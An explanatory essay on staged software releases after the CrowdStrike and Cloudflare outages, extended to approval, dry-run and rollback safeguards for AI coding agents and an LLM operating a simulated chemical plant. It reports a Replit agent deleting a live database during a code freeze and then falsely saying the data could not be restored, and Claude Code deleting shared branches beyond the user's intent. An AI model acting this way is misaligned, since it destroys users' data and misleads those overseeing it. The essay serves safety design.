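CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company released new program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). New detection rules, which were data files that the program read, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers told a US House of Representatives subcommittee that the company sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day, each to all customers in one session.

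CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of the program released in February. That version defined one type of rule as having 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. Every test rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The rules in four releases during March and April also had this wildcard and caused no trouble.

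At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules approved it because that program was also written for 21 inputs. When Windows next reported an event of the kind the rule checked, Falcon tried to read a 21st value past the end of the list and crashed the machine. This happened on about 8.5 million devices.

CrowdStrike staged the release of its code but not of the data that could make the code fail. The staged release in February could not have exposed the mismatch, however many machines were in the first group, because no rule yet used the missing input. A staged release of the July rule would almost certainly have exposed it, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. Even if each machine had independently had only a 50 per cent chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash in a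 group of ten would have been 99.9 per cent.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Crashed machines still had the bad file on disk. Falcon's kernel component loads early during startup to catch malicious software that also starts early, so these machines restarted, read the bad file and crashed again, a cycle that Computer Weekly describes as a boot loop. The good file was available online, but many machines could not stay running long enough to download it.

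CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to delete the file by hand, and might first need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. About 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

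Recovery therefore depended on the machine that the update had disabled. If each machine had kept its last working rule file and switched to it after two failed starts, most could probably have recovered without a network. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell said that after a faulty update in 2007, another security company, Symantec, had already built an automatic return to a working state and begun releasing updates incrementally.

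CrowdStrike now releases rules to a small group first and then to successively wider groups, waiting between stages. This should limit the damage from faults that nobody has thought of. It also fixed this particular fault by making the program check the length of the list before reading from it.

### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare also released its software in stages, but not its configuration, the settings and data that control how the software behaves. Unstaged configuration changes caused two Cloudflare outages in less than three weeks, sixteen months after CrowdStrike's failure.

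The first began on 18 November 2025 with a change to database permissions that Cloudflare's engineers were making gradually (Cloudflare, 2025). One of the company's systems queried this database every five minutes to build a file for detecting automated traffic. After the change, the query returned duplicate entries, and the file grew from about 60 entries to more than 200, past the 200-entry limit in the software that read it. The system sent the file to the whole network, and servers that loaded it began to fail. Customers saw errors from 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

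Making the change gradually made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so when 30 per cent of the database had been updated, each new file had a 30 per cent chance of being bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which the engineers at first took for an attack. They had staged the database change, but each new file went to every server at once. It should have gone to a small group of servers first.

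On 5 December, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each web request that the company's firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched it off. They made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds.

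The change triggered an error that had been in an older version of the software for years. The engineers had used a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, which they had never applied to a rule of this type. The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and the network was back to normal at 09:12. The error affected about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

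Those alerts came two minutes after the damage was complete, so even an instant human response could not have met this abort's time condition. An automatic halt that relied on the same alerts would also have failed. The system has to wait between groups for at least as long as its health measures take to show a problem.

In *Code Orange*, published two weeks later, Cloudflare promised to put configuration changes through the same checks as software. It also planned to make its software use safe default values when a file is invalid. A third change concerned the tools for repair, because many customers could not log in to change their settings during the November outage. The login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare later built a system called Snapstone, which by default releases configuration gradually, monitors its effect and automatically reverses it if it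 causes problems. The design addresses what went wrong in both outages, but Cloudflare's own description is weak evidence of how well the system works.

### When an update is urgent

Security companies send out new rules quickly because attackers move quickly. Meyers told the US House of Representatives subcommittee that customers can now delay CrowdStrike's updates, but that those who do risk missing the latest information about threats. This is a serious objection to staging, because the last group goes without the new rules' protection while the company watches the first group.

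Staging need not take long, though. Suppose a company has 10 million machines and releases an update to 1,000, then 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and finally all the rest. If it observes each of the first four groups for ten minutes before moving on, the last group starts after 40 minutes. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes just to withdraw its faulty file. Ten minutes is too short to find a slow fault, but it is long enough to find one that crashes machines almost at once, and such faults do the most damage when everyone receives them together.

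Whether 40 minutes is too long depends on how much harm an attack does. If one release in 10,000 were as bad as CrowdStrike's and put 8.5 million machines out of use for 10 hours each, releasing to every machine at once would lose an average of 8,500 machine-hours per release. If staging avoids nearly all of this loss, and a successful attack also puts a machine out of use for 10 hours, staging is worthwhile unless the delay lets attackers into more than 850 additional machines per release. If an attack does as much harm as 1,000 lost machine-hours, because the attackers steal data or demand a ransom, the limit is about 8 machines. Delaying a routine rule about a possible threat probably lets attackers into far fewer machines than either limit, but delaying a defence against an attack that is already spreading might not.

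Cloudflare's December outage shows why engineers should ask whether a change is urgent before releasing it everywhere at once. They released the urgent protection against the React vulnerability gradually. Switching off an internal tool wasn't urgent, but that change reached every server in seconds because the only convenient system for making it was also the fastest. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

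In the rare case that an update is urgent, a company can shorten the stages without skipping them. Running an update on 1,000 machines for even two minutes would reveal whether it crashes most of them. A command that turns off something dangerous has the best case for a fast route, for the same reason that "make safe" on a missile launcher should have no prerequisites. But the killswitch was a command of this kind, and it caused the outage, so engineers should test such a command in advance on every kind of rule it might have to disable.

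A staged update also needs some computers to receive it first. CrowdStrike lets customers choose between early access, general release and a further delay, and Meyers suggested early access for test systems. A hospital can protect its most important machines by updating them later, provided that enough other customers accept the risk of updating earlier. But even an early group with enough computers can still miss the faults that matter to the hospital if most of them are spares with little software installed.

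## Staged actions and approvals for AI agents

Engineers write down the stages of a software release before it begins. They cannot fully do this for an AI agent, because the agent chooses each action in response to the result of the last. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and a coding agent called Claude Code, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

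An agent works in a loop. The model proposes a *tool call*, such as a command to delete a file, and ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model. That software is a good place for checks because it can refuse a command even when the model has misunderstood its instructions.

### The steps from permission to undo

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for five years.

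| Step | What happens | An error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain permission | The company gives the agent access to the customer database and nothing else | The agent tries to delete records from the payroll database |
| Show the exact change | The software lists the 212 records that the command would delete | The date filter is wrong and the list includes current customers |
| Execute | The software deletes those records, skipping any that have changed since it made the list | A customer on the list has just placed an order |
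| Verify | A separate query counts the remaining records | The command deleted more than 212 |
| Undo | The software restores the records from a copy | Any mistake that someone notices before the copy expires |

The second step is a *dry run*, which works out what a command would do without doing it. The person who approves the deletion should see the dry run's output, because the agent's description of its plan may contain the same mistake as the command. The approval should cover only the records listed in that output. If the agent repeats the search after the approval and 40 more records now match, it will delete 252 records instead of the approved 212. The software can avoid this by storing the 212 record numbers and deleting only those records.

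A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the system's state from before an action. Restoring it also discards any correct work done since then. If the agent deletes the wrong records at 10 a.m. and someone notices at 3 p.m., restoring the checkpoint would also remove five hours of new orders, so it is usually better to copy back only the missing records. The agent's password should not let it delete the checkpoint, or one bad command could destroy both the data and the copy needed to restore it.

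A *transaction* groups several changes so that a database makes all of them or none. The agent can delete the records, check the result by counting what remains, and then either commit the transaction, which makes the deletion permanent, or cancel it. But an open transaction can block other users, so this method suits an automatic check that takes a second better than a manager's approval that may take hours.

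With *delayed deletion*, the software hides the records at once and erases them after, say, 30 days. People have a month to notice that something is missing. The method is a poor fit for data that the company must erase quickly.

All four techniques work only on systems the designer controls. Rolling back a database does not recall an email the agent has sent, so a customer may have a confirmation for an order that no longer exists. A refund can offset a payment, but the recipient may already have spent the money. If the agent publishes a password, the company can change it, but someone may already have used it to read private data. An agent should therefore finish and verify its internal changes before it sends anything outside. Holding messages in an outbox for five minutes also helps if someone notices the mistake in that time.

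Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If that rate applied independently to every action, an agent that took 100 actions would still have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers' emails. The 0.8 per cent figure is also rough, because Claude judged each call in isolation and could not tell whether some were only tests.

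### Two deletions and the steps they lacked

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

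The missing step was a permission check enforced by the software. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, while the agent's credentials still allowed it to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases would have prevented the loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction. The false statement about restoring the data is a reason to give users an undo function that does not depend on the agent.

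Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a deletion inside the company, which happened after a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program that can exist on one person's computer, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern it had written. The user may have meant only the local copies.

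Here the agent had permission to delete branches, and it had already made a list. It did not show the list to the user before acting on it. A message such as "This will delete 14 branches on the shared server, 3 of them with work from this month" would have exposed the misunderstanding in a few seconds. (The numbers are invented; Anthropic gives neither the date of the incident nor the extent of the loss.)

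### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code long asked users by default to approve each command or file change. In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds.

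Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). They apparently interrupt mainly to steer the work, so the figures are weak evidence that they would stop a dangerous command in time.

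Users who do see prompts approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command or change a file, but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan gives users something to disagree with before the work begins. The comparison doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, because plans may be wrong more often than commands.

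To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Researchers have found the same kind of habituation with computer dialogs.

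Anthropic then gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether the agent may proceed. The published counts show how the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89 per cent. Requiring both approvals would have raised this only to 89.6 per cent, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier let through. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore also harder for people to catch, and adding a tired human reviewer after the classifier would have helped very little.

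The testers had less reason to care than a developer whose own files are at risk, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for real work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents run for longer. Its data from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and nobody knows whether the two groups were doing similar work.

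The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier has to assess how much a request such as "clean up" permits. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

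A third approach is to train the agent to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, that the model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data, in realistic browsing and office tests. OpenAI also says that in the coding tool Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it waits before consequential decisions.

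Asking this way takes less time than stopping for every question, but it depends on the model recognising which decisions are consequential. A low rate of destructive actions does not show that the model asks at the right moments, because an agent that asked about everything would also have a low rate. With such an agent, people would go back to approving prompts without reading them.

### Stopping a coding agent too early or too late

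In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked at the problem from the perspective of the people who have to stop an agent. They applied STPA, a hazard analysis that examines how each command could be unsafe, to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Their example, built from public documents, has three controllers: a software engineer, a safety team and the agent itself, which writes to the company's code. The table paraphrases the timing errors they found.

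| Command | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer shuts down the agent | Before it is clear that the agent has stopped responding | After the agent has refused several commands |
| Engineer sends an instruction | Before the agent has finished processing | After the agent has completed the task badly |
| Engineer changes permissions | None listed | After the agent has finished the task |
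| Safety team shuts down the agent | None listed | After the agent has produced harmful output |
| Agent writes code | Before it has the complete specification | After the engineer has cancelled the task |

They list no timing errors for the agent's shell commands, the text commands it uses to operate a computer. The list should include the agent deleting the old version of a database before it has checked the new one. The Replit case and the deleted branches fall under a different entry, a shell command that goes beyond the task.

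Shutdowns come late partly because agents can act faster than people review their work. In the public descriptions that the study draws on, a human reviewer sees a suspicious session roughly 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds could take another 180 in that time. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the company must detect and stop a safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If the company cannot, it should slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. For code, holding back output is often less disruptive, because the agent can keep working on a separate branch while the live system stays unchanged.

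Shutting down the agent can also do damage. If it deletes an old file before writing the replacement, a shutdown between those steps leaves neither version. A transaction prevents this, as does writing and checking the new file before deleting the old one. The study also describes programs started by the agent that keep running after it stops, and automatic systems that have already picked up its faulty code. A "stop" button for an agent therefore needs the same analysis as any other abort, including a list of everything that has to stop with the agent.

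Readers can use the study to find things to check, but it contains no measurements. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios, which the researchers verified, and another instance of the model grouped them into a few dozen types. The researchers chose not to rank them by likelihood because they had no operational data.

### A language model at the controls of a simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested a language model as the operator of a simulated chemical plant, where its commands had to pass a check before they reached the equipment. The plant had a reactor and a distillation column for making acetone, and was described by 113 variables. The model could change targets, adjust the feed, start a spare pump or operate a few auxiliary systems. It could not override the 11 simulated safety interlocks, which shut down equipment when a reading crosses a limit.

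When a fault occurred, other software collected the alarms and suggested likely causes. The language model then proposed up to three commands with a justification. In four of the five set-ups, a check could send the proposal back with reasons, and the model had at most four attempts. The checks were:

- **Second opinion.** The same language model reviewed the proposal in a separate call.
- **Projection.** A copy of the simulation ran the commands forward for 30 minutes and compared the result with doing nothing.
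- **Rules.** Software checked whether the proposal cited real evidence, named the hazard, followed the procedure and stayed within the model's authority.
- **Rules and projection.** The proposal had to pass the rules and a 30-minute projection.

The projection is a dry run for a process that cannot be undone. Without a language model, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios. The table gives the number of stops with each model and check. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers also tested it in an earlier setup that let it decide again every five minutes.

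| Check before dispatch | GPT-5 nano, every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second opinion | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Projection | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and projection | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Each of these models did better than having no operator, but the benefit of checking was uneven. It was largest for the smallest model, Llama, and for GPT-5 nano when it intervened repeatedly, and it was zero for Mistral. Checking made the outcome worse in the two cases where it was most needed, probably because a model that misreads the plant when proposing a command can misread it again when reviewing one.

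In one scenario, a drum was leaking liquid. Without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, so the control system drew off more liquid and the plant stopped at about minute 23 of the simulation. With no operator at all, it would have lasted until about minute 46. With the projection in place, the plant reduced its feed and used less liquid from the drum, which kept it running until the leak ended.

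Much of the improvement with Llama may have come from supplying missing commands rather than blocking bad ones. In four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked model issued no command. With the rules in place, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The forms and feedback that came with the rules seem to have prompted it to act.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance. All four models are small by 2026 standards. The projection also had the advantage of a perfect copy of the plant, which no real operator has.

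The most important simplification is that the simulated clock paused while the model and the checks were working. When one of the pumps failed at minute 10, the plant stopped at about minute 17 if nobody acted. Mistral with the projection took an average of 405 seconds per decision, or nearly seven minutes, so in a running plant its answer would probably have arrived too late. GPT-5 nano with the rules took 28 seconds, which would have left plenty of time. A fairer test would let the clock run, because a slow check can delay a correct command until it is too late.

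### Harm from many harmless actions

In another plant scenario, a valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor gradually lost capacity. GPT-5 nano responded by reducing the feed and changing the pressure target several times. Each command was within the model's authority. When the second opinion was in place, the reviewing model approved such commands too. Together, the commands upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column. A drum in the column ran low, and the plant stopped at about minute 240, after the original fault had ended.

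Splitting an action into steps makes errors easier to see only if somebody also checks their combined effect. A reviewer who compares each change only with the previous one is like the pilot who sees only another 3 knots. Carlucci and colleagues describe the same pattern in software companies. Reviewers judge each code change separately, while exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate and monitoring rules loosen. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure for speed and reduce the margin of safety. People and tools also judge the agent's next change partly against the code it has already written.

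Limits should apply to totals as well as to single actions. An agent that can spend up to $50 per purchase without approval could spend $10,000 in 200 purchases. A daily limit of $500 would stop it after ten purchases at that price. The daily limit has to apply to the whole account, because ten agents with separate limits could spend $5,000 a day. Reviewers should also regularly compare the current state with a fixed checkpoint, such as the permissions on the first of the month, and ask whether they would approve the whole difference as one change.

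Anthropic's classifier applies the same principle to commands by treating a chain of linked commands as one action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the program does, since "run this file" looks harmless whatever the file contains.

### Approving each action or supervising the work

Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It argues that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits" and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The experiment with the 1,053 testers supports the first claim.

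The second half holds only for actions that are slow or reversible. A developer can watch an agent rewrite a program for 20 minutes, interrupt it and restore the old version. But a command that deletes a database in under a second finishes before even an attentive supervisor can abort it, so the check has to come before execution.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, takes a position between the two. He agrees that constant approval doesn't work and that auto mode is better, but he points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent evidence. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could do harm with. Where it is possible, this is the most dependable of the three approaches, and it would have saved Lemkin's database. It helps less when the job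 requires the harmful tool, as when an agent has to delete old records.

It is sensible to let agents take reversible actions without prior approval, under supervision, and to require human approval only for the few that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, so a person would see about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. Each prompt could show the result of a dry run, which the person would have time to read. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

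Actions are hard to sort because the same command can belong in either group. Sending code to a company's private server is routine and easy to reverse, but sending it to a public website may reveal it permanently. Auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it allows the transfer. It also checks what unsaved work exists before a command that could discard it. If the software cannot find out where the code is going or what a command would erase, it should treat the action as irreversible and ask.
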